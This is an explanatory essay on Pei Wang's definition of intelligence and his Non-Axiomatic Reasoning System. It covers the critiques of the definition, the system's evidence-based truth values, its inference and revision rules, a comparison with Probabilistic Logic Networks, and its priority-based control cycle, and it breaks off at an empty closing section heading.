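# Pei Wang's "The Logic of Intelligence" and the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System

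## The chapter and its definition of intelligence

Pei Wang's *The Logic of Intelligence* is a 32-page chapter in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2007 Springer anthology edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. He uses this definition to work out the design of a reasoning program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). "Non-axiomatic" means that new evidence can revise any belief in the program, though the rules for revising beliefs stay fixed.

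The project predates the book. Wang's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 1986 master's thesis at Peking University on a reasoning system that could handle uncertainty, and a 1995 doctoral dissertation on NARS at Indiana University. At Indiana he worked in the research group of Douglas Hofstadter, whose *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he helped translate into Chinese. He cites Hofstadter several times in the chapter.

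The anthology was named after artificial general intelligence (AGI), then a new term for AI meant to work across all kinds of problems. Wang recalled in *Will ChatGPT and its successors be Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023) that early attempts at general-purpose systems had failed so often that most researchers turned to specific problems. A small group who disliked this change chose the new term, partly because psychologists already spoke of "general intelligence". The group did not agree on what the term meant, and Wang remarks in the chapter that the anthology is itself evidence of the disagreement.

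### A definition to build from

Wang wants a "working definition" of intelligence that is concrete enough to guide the building of a system. A researcher can adopt such a definition without believing that it captures the whole concept. He argues that everyone who builds AI has a working definition, whether or not they notice it, and that later research can hardly make up for a bad one.

Wang compares candidate definitions using four requirements from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had faced the same difficulty with "probability". The first is similarity to ordinary usage: normal people should qualify as intelligent, and ordinary computers as unintelligent or much less intelligent. A definition should also be exact, so it can't rely on words as vague as "mind" or "consciousness". It should be fruitful, so that researchers can tell from it what to assume and what to ignore. Finally, it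 should be as simple as the other requirements allow. These requirements can conflict, and Wang accepts that some definitions are better than others but no single one is right.

Wang proposes defining intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system adapts by learning from experience, changing its internal structure to get closer to its goals as if the future will resemble the past. Wang defines insufficiency by three conditions.

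- **Finite.** The system has a constant capacity for processing information.
- **Real-time.** Every task has a time requirement attached.
- **Open.** The system accepts any knowledge or task that its interface language can express, including knowledge that contradicts what it already believes.

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Wang called the three together the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources, or AIKR. They are stricter than they look. Every machine is finite, for example, but Wang wants the machine to manage its own shortage. In his online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he points out that when someone saves a file to a full disk, the person decides what to delete. He also notes there that an algorithm that needs three seconds usually gives the user nothing after two, and nothing more after seven than it gave after three. A system that works in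 real time in Wang's sense has to cope with whatever time the situation leaves it, and new tasks may arrive while it is busy with old ones.

"Insufficient" is also a stronger word than "limited". The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had already described "bounded rationality", the reasonable choices of agents with limited information and time. But a limited system could accept only the tasks it can handle, and Wang does not allow this under AIKR. A system may know enough for many simple tasks, but it cannot count on knowing enough for the next one.

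Adaptation and insufficiency depend on each other. A system with enough knowledge and time would never have a reason to change. If a system is short of both and does not adapt, it makes no attempt to improve, which Wang regards as effectively denying the shortage. He adds that adaptation is the attempt, whether or not it succeeds. An adjustment that made sense given past experience is still adaptive even if the world changes abruptly and the adjustment makes things worse.

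Under Wang's definition, an unintelligent program is often the better tool. If both kinds of system can solve a problem, Wang prefers the unintelligent one because it guarantees a correct solution. For example, nobody wants a program to be creative when it adds numbers. Intelligence is useful only in environments that change too much for a fixed procedure but slowly enough that past experience still helps.

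### Four aims that Wang rejects

AI researchers broadly agree that their systems should resemble the human mind, but they disagree about what kind of resemblance matters. Wang argues for his own answer partly by pointing out problems with the others.

Wang disagrees with those who would pursue AI by copying the brain. He argues that even a perfect neuron-by-neuron model would be a success for neuroscience and not for AI, because AI is the attempt to describe a mind without reference to its biological material. In the 2019 article he compares this to flight, where "to fly" and "to fly as a bird" are both reasonable engineering goals, but anyone who confuses them will reject good aircraft.

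Others would copy human behaviour and judge success by the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Wang argues that to pass honestly, a machine would need human experience, and therefore a body that feels human, human motives and others who treat it as human. This would make it an artificial human. Passing the test may be sufficient for intelligence, but it cannot be necessary, because an intelligent alien could fail. Turing granted that a machine might think in a way very different from ours.

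A third group equates intelligence with solving hard problems, and Wang asks for whom they are hard. If they are hard for people, then a database program is already intelligent, since no human can match it. If they are hard for computers, then AI is whatever nobody has yet programmed, and each problem leaves the field once it is solved.

The remaining aim is to reproduce a set of cognitive functions, such as reasoning, perception and memory, one at a time. Wang thinks that a function studied alone comes out distorted, and that tools built on different assumptions will not fit together afterwards. If the functions are all products of one tangled mechanism, it may be easier to reproduce them together than to reproduce any one of them. The argument depends heavily on that condition, which Wang supports more by plausibility than by evidence. The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport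 disputes it in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2020), arguing that separate modules under a central coordinator might work, and that mathematics and physics have progressed well enough in fragments.

Wang's definition belongs to a fifth family, which looks for principles. In the 2019 article's notation, P is everything an agent perceives over a stretch of time, S is the internal states it passes through, and A is everything it does. Copying the brain requires matching all three to a human's, while copying behaviour requires matching P and A. Problem-solving requires only that, at some moments, a similar problem p gets a similar answer a. For cognitive functions, the match must be in the mapping a = f(p), from one problem to one answer. For principles, it must be in A = F(P), which maps the whole history of perception to the whole history of action, so what the system does with a question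 depends on everything that happened to it before the question arrived.

### Reasoning with and without axioms

Wang then applies the definition to reasoning systems, which are programs with a formal language, inference rules, a memory, and a way of choosing the next step. He picks them because they are general-purpose and because most work on them starts from the opposite assumptions, which makes the contrast easy to see. He does not think that intelligence requires a reasoning system.

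The pure-axiomatic system is at one end. Its axioms contain all the knowledge it needs from the start, and they stay true. Its rules guarantee a correct answer to every valid question, its memory never fills up, and its algorithm always finishes in time. Leibniz, Boole and Hilbert dreamed of such systems. By Wang's definition these systems have no intelligence, but they are very useful in mathematics, where one can ignore deadlines and changes of mind.

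Most reasoning systems in AI are semi-axiomatic, meaning that their designers assume knowledge and resources are insufficient in some respects but sufficient in others. A "non-monotonic" logic, for instance, lets a program withdraw a conclusion when new evidence arrives, but its designer may still assume unlimited processing time. Wang calls these systems intelligent in certain aspects. NARS aims to be non-axiomatic, which requires assuming that knowledge and resources are insufficient in every respect.

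The inference rules and control strategy of NARS seem to be an exception, since they never change while it runs. Wang answers that a fixed rule is not an axiom. The system can revise the content of its knowledge, but not its method of revision. He kept the method fixed for practical reasons. A program that rewrote its own rules would need further fixed rules for the rewriting, and changes at that level are often dangerous and hard to get right. He also wanted ordinary learning to work before trying anything more ambitious.

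### The case against the definition

Wang's definition contrasts most sharply with that of the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who wrote in 2007 that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". Their ideal is AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs the computable explanations consistent with its observations, favours the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI needs infinite computing power, but Legg and Hutter do not count this against it. They call adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence "superfluous, or wrong".

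They make two arguments, which *A General Theory of Intelligence* quotes. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. And if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it *more* intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

Wang replies that an agent with unlimited resources is a different kind of thing, and that a limited agent does not necessarily become more like one as its resources grow. He also observes that tests of intelligence have time limits, and that people do not usually call it intelligent to try every possibility and keep the best. This is a persuasive reason to study limited agents separately, but a less persuasive reason to call only them intelligent. The rat is a particular problem for Wang because he lists efficient use of resources among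 the things that make one system more intelligent than another, so he should rank the rat higher. The powerful computer is less of a problem. AIXI has unlimited time but has to learn about its environment, so on Wang's scale it would presumably count as semi-axiomatic and partly intelligent.

Wang also objects that AIXI's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. This is too strong as stated, because in the AIXI framework what the agent perceives next can depend on all its past actions. But the agent cannot change the law by which the environment responds.

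Legg and Hutter have a clear advantage in measurement, since their definition comes with a formal score. Wang's book gives a system the degree m/n if it is more intelligent than m of the n systems comparable to it. This ranking does not specify which systems are comparable, and Wang admits that it cannot rank two arbitrary systems.

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a set of commentaries on the 2019 article in 2020, together with a response from Wang. In one of them, *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argued that the one-sentence definition fails Carnap's requirement of exactness, which Wang himself had invoked. Stone (2020) found that the definition becomes clear only after two and a half pages of explanation. He thought it perfectly good as *a* definition, but worried about researchers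 who use narrow definitions to dictate what counts as AI. He has a point about exactness, because the definition depends heavily on its three conditions and takes a paragraph to state in full. Even then, it does not specify how much adaptation is enough.

Rapaport complained that Wang defines "intelligence" but not "artificial", and he objected more strongly to the contrast between intelligence and computation. He noted that AI programs have always used heuristics, and that a heuristic is itself an algorithm whose answer is good enough for the problem at hand. If NARS runs on a computer, it runs algorithms too. Wang had anticipated this objection in the 2019 article, where he grants that every step in NARS is algorithmic. But he says the system combines the steps anew for each problem, depending on its state at that moment, so no algorithm exists for the *type* of problem. The distinction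 is coherent, but it is between levels of description, since NARS still computes a function over its whole history.

Rapaport also passed on a remark by Daniel Schlegel about the AI effect, the habit of no longer calling a problem AI once a program solves it. Schlegel said that Wang's definition would contain the same effect without the word "capacity", because an action would stop being intelligent once it no longer needed adaptation. In his online book, Wang accepts something close to this. He holds that solving a problem takes intelligence until someone has solved it, after which computation is enough, and he finds the effect "just fair".

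The warmest response came from Kristinn Thórisson, an editor of the issue and Wang's co-author on several papers. His *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (2020) calls the definition the most important one so far but calls "adaptation" too loose, since sand adapts to a bucket and species adapt by evolution. He would also require that the agent, or someone else, can add constraints to the adaptation at will, as when a person has to do the dishes without breaking them, or before noon. Wang had already excluded evolution by confining adaptation to the lifetime of a single system, but the amendment adds a second reason to exclude it, because no one can add constraints to evolution at will.

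Other commentators wanted the definition to give more weight to success. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, thought that performance on tasks should count for more. Sutton (2020), in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, discussed a definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and added that whether a system has a goal depends partly on how an observer looks at it, as with a thermostat. Wang's online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, now includes goals too. It describes intelligence as an "experience-driven form of adaptation" and as the ability of an information system "to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources". This is in slight tension with his view that adaptation is an attempt and not a result. Bowen Xu, also at Temple, has kept closer to the older wording. Xu (2024), in *What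 is Meant by AGI?*, defines general intelligence as adaptation to open environments, following certain principles and using limited resources, although Wang had found the word "limited" too weak.

### Do language models qualify?

Wang thinks not. In the 2023 essay, written just after OpenAI released GPT-4, he described ChatGPT as a statistical summary of how people use language, which human trainers then adjust by reward and punishment. When its training text contains little on a topic, the system gives the statistically closest answer, so he expected it to be of little use for problems "beyond the current human consensus".

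His example was the logical rule that "A is B" and "B is C" imply "A is C", whatever the letters stand for. ChatGPT reasoned well in some cases and badly in others, and it often did better where it had more training data. A system applying the rule would not show that pattern, so Wang concluded that ChatGPT was imitating the way people talk when they reason.

Two years later, Wang (2025) put the objection differently in a set of lecture slides, *Fundamental Limitations of Large Language Models in Reasoning*. He acknowledged that each new model usually fixes some of the earlier failures, but he concentrated on how the models work. A rule of inference, in his sense, is built into a system and operates automatically, whereas "Lightning, then thunder" is a learned belief that the system needs a rule to use. He argued that a language model can be taught the rules of logic but will acquire them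 as beliefs, and that it can then solve many reasoning problems without having a reasoning mechanism in the traditional sense.

The 2023 forecast has failed. By late 2026 AI systems built on language models had solved several famous open problems in mathematics, and an open problem is by definition beyond the current consensus. These successes don't refute the later argument about mechanism, which allows for solved problems, or the definition, which never equated intelligence with results. But they make it harder to argue that language models fall outside the definition. In the chapter Wang describes hard problems as those for which the solver has insufficient knowledge and resources, and in 2019 he explained that he meant insufficient at the moment when work on the task begins. By that standard a system that proves an open conjecture has been working with insufficient knowledge. Anyone who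 denies that the system is intelligent therefore has to argue that it did not adapt.

A language model's weights, the numerical settings produced by training, stay fixed while the model is in use. Yet within a conversation, the model can use a new notation once the user has explained it, and an early correction can change later answers. Neither the essay nor the slides discuss whether this counts as adaptation, so any answer has to be inferred from Wang's definition.

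Within a single conversation, a language model seems to count as intelligent under Wang's definition. Its answer to the same question changes with what came before, which is how Wang's online book distinguishes intelligence from instinct. Fixed weights do not disqualify the model by themselves, because NARS also has fixed rules. In the formula A = F(P), F stays constant while the history P grows, and this describes a model that rereads the conversation before each reply fairly well.

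The parallel fails because NARS and language models keep their beliefs in different places. The fixed part of NARS consists mostly of rules, and NARS can revise its beliefs about the world. A language model's weights hold much of what it "knows" about the world. A conversation can override a false belief in the weights but cannot remove it, and the correction is lost when the conversation ends.

The three conditions also give a mixed result. Language models are very open, since they accept almost anything a person can put into words, including contradictions. They are finite because they can read only a limited amount of text at once, but often the surrounding software, not the model, cuts or condenses the text when it exceeds that limit. That software also largely handles deadlines and competing tasks. A bare language model therefore looks semi-axiomatic, which in Wang's terms means intelligent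 in certain aspects.

An agent that keeps notes between sessions, and decides for itself what to keep, has a better claim to meeting Wang's definition. Its experience outlasts the conversation, and the system to judge is then the model together with its notes. A defender of Wang could answer that the beliefs in the weights still change only when a company retrains the model. The chapter's example of a system that does not adapt is one that can acquire new knowledge only through redesign. The strength of this answer depends on how much of the agent's behavior comes from its weights rather than its notes.

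## How NARS measures evidence and draws conclusions

Most formal logic assumes a complete description of the world against which beliefs can be checked, but a system that learns from experience has no such description. In the usual approach, model-theoretic semantics, a logician specifies a model, which is a set of objects and the relations among them. An interpretation links each term of the formal language to something in the model. "Ravens are black" is true if every raven in the model is black. The reasoning program cannot change what its terms mean or which of its sentences are true.

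Wang argues that this cannot work for NARS, which has to operate with insufficient knowledge and resources. Experience also describes the environment, but it keeps growing, has gaps and is often inconsistent. He therefore proposes an "experience-grounded semantics". The truth of a statement is the degree to which past experience confirms it, and the meaning of a term is its relations to other terms in that experience. Truth in this sense differs from one system to another, though the evidence constrains it. It can change even when no new information arrives, because NARS may process evidence that it received earlier but had no time for.

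### What counts as evidence

This semantics needs a way to count evidence, which Wang finds hard to provide in predicate logic, the standard formal language of mathematics. There, "ravens are black" becomes "for every x, if x is a raven, then x is black". The natural approach, counting each object that fits the sentence as positive evidence and each object that violates it as negative evidence, has two problems. First, a single white raven makes the sentence false, but black ravens don't change its truth value, however many there are. Second, every object counts as evidence. Even a white shoe counts in favour of ravens being black, because it is not a raven and so fits the sentence.

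The philosopher Carl Hempel made this second problem famous as the paradox of confirmation. Many statisticians accept the shoe as evidence but argue that it is extremely weak. Wang wants a language in which it is not evidence at all, and he finds one in term logic, the tradition that began with Aristotle's syllogisms.

The basic sentence in NARS is the inheritance statement "S → P", read roughly as "S is a kind of P". By definition, every term inherits from itself, and if S → M and M → P, then S → P. The *extension* of a term is the set of its specializations, and its *intension* is the set of its generalizations. "Bird" might have "raven" and "swan" in its extension, and "animal" and "feathered thing" in its intension. If S → P holds perfectly, P's extension includes all of S's, and S's intension includes all of P's. If it holds imperfectly, NARS can count the terms for which this inclusion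 holds and those for which it fails.

- **Positive evidence** for S → P is any term in the extensions of both S and P, or in the intensions of both.
- **Negative evidence** is any term in the extension of S but not of P, or in the intension of P but not of S.

A black raven is positive evidence for "raven → black thing", and a white raven is negative evidence. A white shoe is irrelevant because it is neither a kind of raven nor a generalization of "black thing". Properties count as evidence as well as instances. If a system has learned that birds have feathers and can fly, then a penguin's feathers are positive evidence for "penguin → bird", and its inability to fly is negative evidence.

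### Frequency and confidence

Let w⁺ be the amount of positive evidence and w the total. The truth value of a statement is then a pair of numbers:

- **frequency:** f = w⁺/w
- **confidence:** c = w/(w + k), where k is a constant, normally 1

Nine positive cases in ten give f = 0.9 and c = 10/11, or about 0.91.

Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, explained why one number is not enough. A system that has seen one crow, a black one, and a system that has seen 10,000 crows, all black, both give "crows are black" a frequency of 1, but new evidence can change the first system's estimate much more easily. The first system's confidence is 0.5, and the second's is 0.9999.

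Confidence measures how stable the frequency is. If one more case arrives after the nine in ten, the frequency must fall between 9/11 and 10/11, an interval whose width, 1/11, equals 1 − c. The constant k sets how much future evidence the system considers. Wang calls it a "personality parameter" because a larger k makes a system more cautious and no value is best for every system. High confidence means only that a little new evidence will not change a belief's frequency much, not that the frequency is close to some true value.

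To choose between statements, NARS combines each statement's frequency f and confidence c into an expectation, e = c(f − ½) + ½. The lower the confidence, the closer the expectation is to one half. A remedy that worked in its only trial has an expectation of 0.75. One that worked in nine of ten trials has 0.86, so NARS prefers it despite its lower frequency. When two answers concern the same statement, NARS chooses the one with higher confidence.

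The input to NARS is a stream of statements that already have truth values, and its rules calculate new truth values from those. NARS does not literally count cases, so a value of (0.9, 0.91) means that the belief is as strong as if the system had checked ten clear cases and nine had succeeded.

### The rules of inference

Each of the three basic rules takes two premises that share a term, M, and links the two remaining terms. The first premise has the truth value (f₁, c₁) and the second (f₂, c₂).

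| Rule | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | M → P | S → M | S → P | f₁f₂ | f₁f₂c₁c₂ |
| Induction | M → P | M → S | S → P | f₁ | f₂c₁c₂/(f₂c₁c₂ + 1) |
| Abduction | P → M | S → M | S → P | f₂ | f₁c₁c₂/(f₁c₁c₂ + 1) |

Deduction applies a general belief to a narrower case. Induction generalizes from a shared instance. Abduction guesses from a shared property. For example, abduction reasons that ravens are black and this bird is black, so perhaps this bird is a raven.

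Wang derives the formulas by first treating every number as either 0 or 1. In induction, M is evidence about S → P only if M is an S and both premises have confidence 1, so the total evidence is "f₂ and c₁ and c₂". The evidence is positive if M is also a P, which adds "and f₁". He then lets the numbers take any value between 0 and 1 and replaces "and" with multiplication, which gives w = f₂c₁c₂ and w⁺ = f₁f₂c₁c₂. Dividing w⁺ by w gives f = f₁, and substituting w into the definition of confidence gives the formula in the table. The argument for abduction is the same, except that M is a shared generalization.

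The deduction formula took longer to settle. The version in the 2001 paper gave a firm negative conclusion whenever one premise was certainly true and the other certainly false, regardless of which was true. By that rule, "crows are birds" and "penguins are not crows" imply that penguins are not birds. The chapter's formula gives that conclusion a confidence of zero, so NARS learns nothing from the pair. But "ravens are birds" and "birds are not mammals" also yield nothing under this rule, although most people would infer that ravens are not mammals.

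The fourth rule, revision, merges two truth values for the same statement. It converts each confidence back into an amount of evidence, w = c/(1 − c), and adds the amounts:

- f = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂)/(w₁ + w₂)
- c = (w₁ + w₂)/(w₁ + w₂ + 1)

If nine of ten crows were black in one set of observations and three of four in another, revision gives 12 of 14.

### A worked example

Suppose NARS holds "raven → black thing" and "raven → bird", both with the truth value (1, 0.9). Induction gives "bird → black thing" a frequency of 1. The amount of evidence is 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the confidence is 0.81/1.81, or about 0.45.

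The system then observes a white swan. "Swan → black thing" has the value (0, 0.9) and "swan → bird" has (1, 0.9), so induction gives "bird → black thing" the value (0, 0.45). This conflicts with the earlier conclusion, and revision merges the two. Each carries 0.81 units of evidence, all positive in one case and all negative in the other, so the result is (0.5, 0.62). The evidence on whether birds are black is now evenly split, but there is more of it than before. Deduction from the merged belief and "parrot → bird" (1, 0.9) gives "parrot → black thing" the value (0.5, 0.28).

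The raven premises also support the reverse generalization, "black thing → bird", at (1, 0.45). The swan does not count against it, because a white thing is not evidence about whether black things are birds.

A single inductive or abductive step can never produce a confidence above 0.5, because one shared term supplies at most one unit of evidence. Only revision can raise confidence above that of the premises, and with premises as strong as these, the system would need twelve separate kinds of black bird to reach 0.9. This sensibly limits hasty generalization, but the counting is crude. A belief about ravens that summarizes thousands of birds supplies at most one unit of evidence about birds in general, the same maximum as a belief about a single pet parrot.

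Revision is safe only if the two bodies of evidence are separate, because otherwise the system could become more confident by counting the same observation twice. In *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification*, Wang (2010) guards against this by giving every input sentence a serial number and every conclusion a "stamp" that lists the inputs behind it. If the stamps of two beliefs share a number, NARS keeps the more confident belief as its answer instead of merging them. Stamps have a maximum length, so the system may miss an overlap after a long chain of inference, which Wang accepts as unavoidable when resources are short.

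The stamps also cannot detect copied testimony. The specification treats each occurrence of a repeated sentence as separate evidence, so a rumour that reaches the system ten times counts as ten pieces of evidence. NARS could learn to distrust a source, but the revision rule does not do this automatically.

### Why not use probability theory?

Wang gives four reasons not to use probability theory directly, even though frequency resembles a probability and confidence resembles a sample size.

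- Evidence for S → P includes shared properties, whereas the conditional probability of P given S concerns only instances.
- Each statement has its own body of evidence. Two premises are therefore like probabilities from two different distributions, and standard theory has few results for combining those.
- Input may come from different sources that contradict one another.
- When new knowledge arrives, the system usually lacks the time to update every earlier belief.

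The last two reasons are less decisive than the others, because any practical system faces contradictory sources and limited time, and a probabilistic program can respond with approximations, as NARS does in its own way. The first reason holds only for someone who wants to count properties as evidence. The second is the most substantial, because a system that learns piecemeal has no single probability distribution to use.

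In the 2001 paper, Wang also objected that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A probability of 0.5 could describe a coin that has never been tossed or one that has been tossed a thousand times. The usual reply is to keep a distribution over possible frequencies, which narrows as data arrive. Wang answered that this assumes a true frequency exists, and that an open system has no grounds for that assumption.

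Yet the same paper shows that, for repeated, independent observations of an event with a constant chance, the statistician Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability gives the same interval as NARS. The expectation formula also closely resembles a standard Bayesian result. The pair of numbers is therefore compatible with probability theory in this simplest case. NARS differs from probability theory mainly in the rules that combine different statements.

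### Probabilistic Logic Networks

Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the anthology, developed a rival system, Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), to capture the main features of NARS in a framework compatible with probability theory. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (Goertzel, 2024) explains how the two systems differ. PLN gives a probability to each term as well as each statement, so it needs an estimate of how common ravens, birds and black things are in a given context. In induction, it uses Bayes' rule to turn "ravens are birds" into the chance that a bird is a raven, and then applies deduction.

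The difference is large in the raven example. Suppose that a tenth of the things in some context are birds, a thousandth are ravens and a fifth are black, and that all ravens are black birds. Then only 1% of birds are ravens. PLN's standard deduction formula treats the other birds as about as likely to be black as anything else, and it estimates that 21% of birds are black. NARS gives "bird → black thing" a frequency of 1 and relies on low confidence to limit the effect of the error. PLN's answer is clearly better if those background figures are available and reliable, but NARS can reason without them.

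Goertzel simplified PLN's formulas for the case where the term probabilities are too uncertain to be of much use. He then compared the product of strength (PLN's counterpart to frequency) and confidence in PLN and NARS. The products were identical for deduction and nearly identical for induction. Only the products agreed, because the systems divide them differently between the two numbers. When the term probabilities are well known, he found that individual inferences usually come out very differently.

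His comparison used the older NARS deduction formula with k = 0.5. The last column below shows the results of the chapter's formulas for the same premises, with k = 1.

| Rule | PLN | NARS in the comparison | NARS with the chapter's formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.127 |
| Induction | 0.302 | 0.301 | 0.201 |
| Abduction | 0.084 | 0.118 | 0.069 |

Deduction and induction no longer match closely, while abduction matches somewhat better. The comparison therefore supports the claim that PLN broadly resembles one version of NARS, but it provides little evidence about the system in the chapter.

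Goertzel also suspects that NARS relies on a hidden independence assumption. PLN's standard deduction formula relies openly on the assumption that, among things that are M, being an S has no bearing on being a P. Multiplying frequencies, as NARS does, seems to require the same assumption. If half of students are athletes and half of athletes are tall, multiplication suggests that a quarter of students are tall, but it could be that all of the student athletes are tall, or that none are.

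Wang states an independence condition in the 2010 specification, so the assumption is not entirely hidden. The condition is that the value of one number places no bounds on the value of another, and Wang holds that premises with separate evidence satisfy it. But separate evidence does not ensure that student athletes are typical athletes, so the suspicion is partly justified. The conclusion about students can have a confidence of at most 0.25, however, which protects NARS because direct evidence about their height will soon outweigh it.

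### The Chinese room

Wang also uses his semantics to answer the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a person who knows no Chinese in a room with a rule book for answering Chinese messages. The replies look fluent, but the person understands none of them, and Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Wang takes Searle's central argument to be that a system without an interpretation has no access to what its symbols mean. He considers this valid for model-theoretic semantics, where meanings lie in a model outside the system. He says the argument fails for NARS because meaning there consists of relations that the system has itself experienced.

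This answers the argument as Wang states it, but it does not refute the thought experiment. The person in the room could run NARS by hand, with a card for every Chinese term and every truth value. The cards would hold all the relations that make up meaning in Wang's sense, but the person still would not know which term meant "raven". A defender could say that the whole system understands, even if the person does not. Searle responded that the person could memorize everything, and then nothing outside the person could be doing the understanding.

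Li (2012), in *A Non-Classical Syllogism with Self-control*, raises a related difficulty. An ordered record of every relation among a system's terms would contain only more symbols, so experience-grounded semantics "can be seen as pure syntax". The course notes in Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence* partly agree, since they liken Wang's semantics to proof-theoretic semantics, which explains meaning through rules of inference. Li finds a similar problem with the alternative, a logician's model. Its objects are usually just labels defined in set theory, which is another formal system, so the model does not connect the word "raven" to real ravens either.

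Wang's best resource here is an extension he sketched in 1998 in *Grounding the Meaning of Symbols on the System's Experience*, where he suggested that some nodes in a system's network of beliefs could correspond to sensors or actions. A robot could then connect "raven" to what its camera detects. Without such connections, someone could replace every term in NARS with an arbitrary code without changing any truth value, which makes it hard to say that the terms are about birds. Searle thought that a camera would only supply more symbols. Wang's semantics gives a reason to doubt this, but it assumes that experienced relations are enough for meaning, which Searle denies.

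### Beyond "S is a kind of P"

The language of NARS, called Narsese, can express more than categories. A relation becomes an inheritance statement about an ordered group of terms, so "water dissolves salt" is "(water, salt) → dissolve". A whole statement can also serve as a term, so Narsese can express "Tom knows that birds are animals" and "if this, then that". A question is a statement that needs a truth value or has a blank to fill. A goal is a statement that the system should make true by carrying out operations.

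Funakoshi (2022), in *Non-Axiomatic Term Logic*, admires this approach but objects that NARS connects two premises only if they contain the same symbol, or if it already has a belief that two symbols are similar. Funakoshi would represent terms as points in a continuous space, as neural networks do, so that similar terms could also connect premises. Funakoshi also doubts that a fixed set of links between terms can be right. For example, NARS has a special link for individuals, which are supposed to have nothing more specific beneath them, but a named piece of music has arrangements and performances beneath it. If a system learned such distinctions from experience, nobody could design all its truth functions by hand.

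The first criticism is right about a real limitation, because a person who reads "crow" where they expected "raven" can see the connection without a stored belief. Funakoshi's logic was a theory without an implementation, so it is harder to judge whether the proposed remedy is better. Replacing the hand-made functions would also lose one of the attractions of NARS, that anyone can trace a conclusion to its premises and recalculate its truth value.

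Wang has kept the core of the design. The second edition of his textbook *Non-Axiomatic Logic* came out in 2025, and according to the publisher's description on Momox Books, the new theory is mainly in the later chapters. The edition also explains the reasons for the design more fully, adds exercises and comparisons with other models, and corrects errors. Temple University's course page *Semantics and Uncertainty*, which assigns the book's third chapter, still covers experience-grounded semantics and the two-number truth value.

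## How NARS shares out its limited time, and what was built from the design

NARS's inference rules determine which conclusions it could draw, but it has time to draw very few of them. A separate control mechanism picks the premises for each inference step.

### Concepts, bags and the working cycle

A task is a piece of knowledge, a question or a goal that NARS has to process. Each term has a "concept", which stores every belief and task with that term as its subject or predicate. "Bird → animal" is therefore stored in the concepts for both "bird" and "animal". The basic rules need premises that share a term, so each inference step can take place inside a single concept.

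For these stores Wang designed a data structure that he calls a bag. The memory as a whole is roughly a bag of concepts, and each concept contains a bag of beliefs and a bag of tasks. A bag has a fixed capacity, and each item in it has a priority, the number that sets its share of the system's time in the near future. NARS can do three things with a bag:

- put an item in, removing the item with the lowest priority if the bag is full
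- take out a particular item by name
- take out an item at random, with a probability proportional to its priority

If a bag holds three items with priorities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, their chances of selection are 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%, so even the lowest-priority item gets some attention. Each operation takes the same time however many items the bag holds, so the system does not slow down as it learns.

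NARS runs by repeating one cycle:

1. Pick a concept from memory by priority.
2. Pick a task from that concept by priority.
3. Pick a belief from the same concept by priority.
4. Apply whichever inference rules fit the pair, which may produce new tasks and beliefs.
5. Adjust the priorities of the concept, task and belief, and put them back.
6. Put the new items into their bags, and report a solution if one of them is the best so far for a user's task.

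Priority depends on importance and relevance. A user can give a task an initial priority, which the system then adjusts based on experience. A belief that supplies the best answer so far gains priority, while the task it answered loses some because further work on it is less urgent. A new task raises the priority of the concepts it mentions. All priorities decay with time, so a concept that has not been relevant for a while becomes less active.

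In an example from the chapter, a user asks NARS whether a dove is a kind of bird. Suppose NARS already has the belief "dove → bird", with an illustrative frequency of 1 and confidence of 0.8. In one cycle, it picks the concept "dove", then the question, then this belief. The belief answers the question, so NARS reports it, raises the belief's priority and lowers the question's.

The question stays in the bag. In a later cycle NARS picks it again, this time with the belief "dove → pigeon" (1, 0.9). This belief doesn't answer the question, but could help answer it if pigeons are birds. NARS runs the deduction rule backwards to produce a new question, "is a pigeon a kind of bird?", gives it a lower priority, and files it under "pigeon" and "bird".

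If the system also believes "pigeon → bird" (1, 0.9), it can take a further step and deduce "dove → bird" with a confidence of 0.81. If this conclusion and the original belief rest on separate evidence, revision merges them and raises the confidence to 0.89. NARS then gives the user a second, better-supported answer to a question it had already answered.

### Answers that can change

NARS may give no answer to a question, one answer or several, whereas a conventional algorithm gives one and stops. NARS cannot determine whether its latest answer is the last. It stops working on a question when other tasks leave no time for it, whether or not it has found a good answer. The same question with the same initial priority therefore gets more processing time when the system is idle than when it is busy.

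Forgetting is a side effect of this competition. NARS rarely reaches items with low priority, and it loses items pushed out of a full bag. This keeps it from getting stuck on a question it cannot answer, because the question gradually loses priority. But past usefulness is an imperfect guide to future need, so NARS could forget which mushroom is poisonous if nobody mentioned mushrooms for a long time.

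NARS may also answer the same question differently the second time, even if it has learned nothing in between, because other tasks have changed its priorities. Wang notes that its behaviour is still determined by its initial state and complete experience, though in practice no observer could follow all of that. NARS is therefore awkward to test, since a score describes a system with a particular history.

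The logic has been fairly stable for years, but researchers are still changing the control mechanism. Later developers replaced the bag's random selection, for example.

### From prototypes to working software

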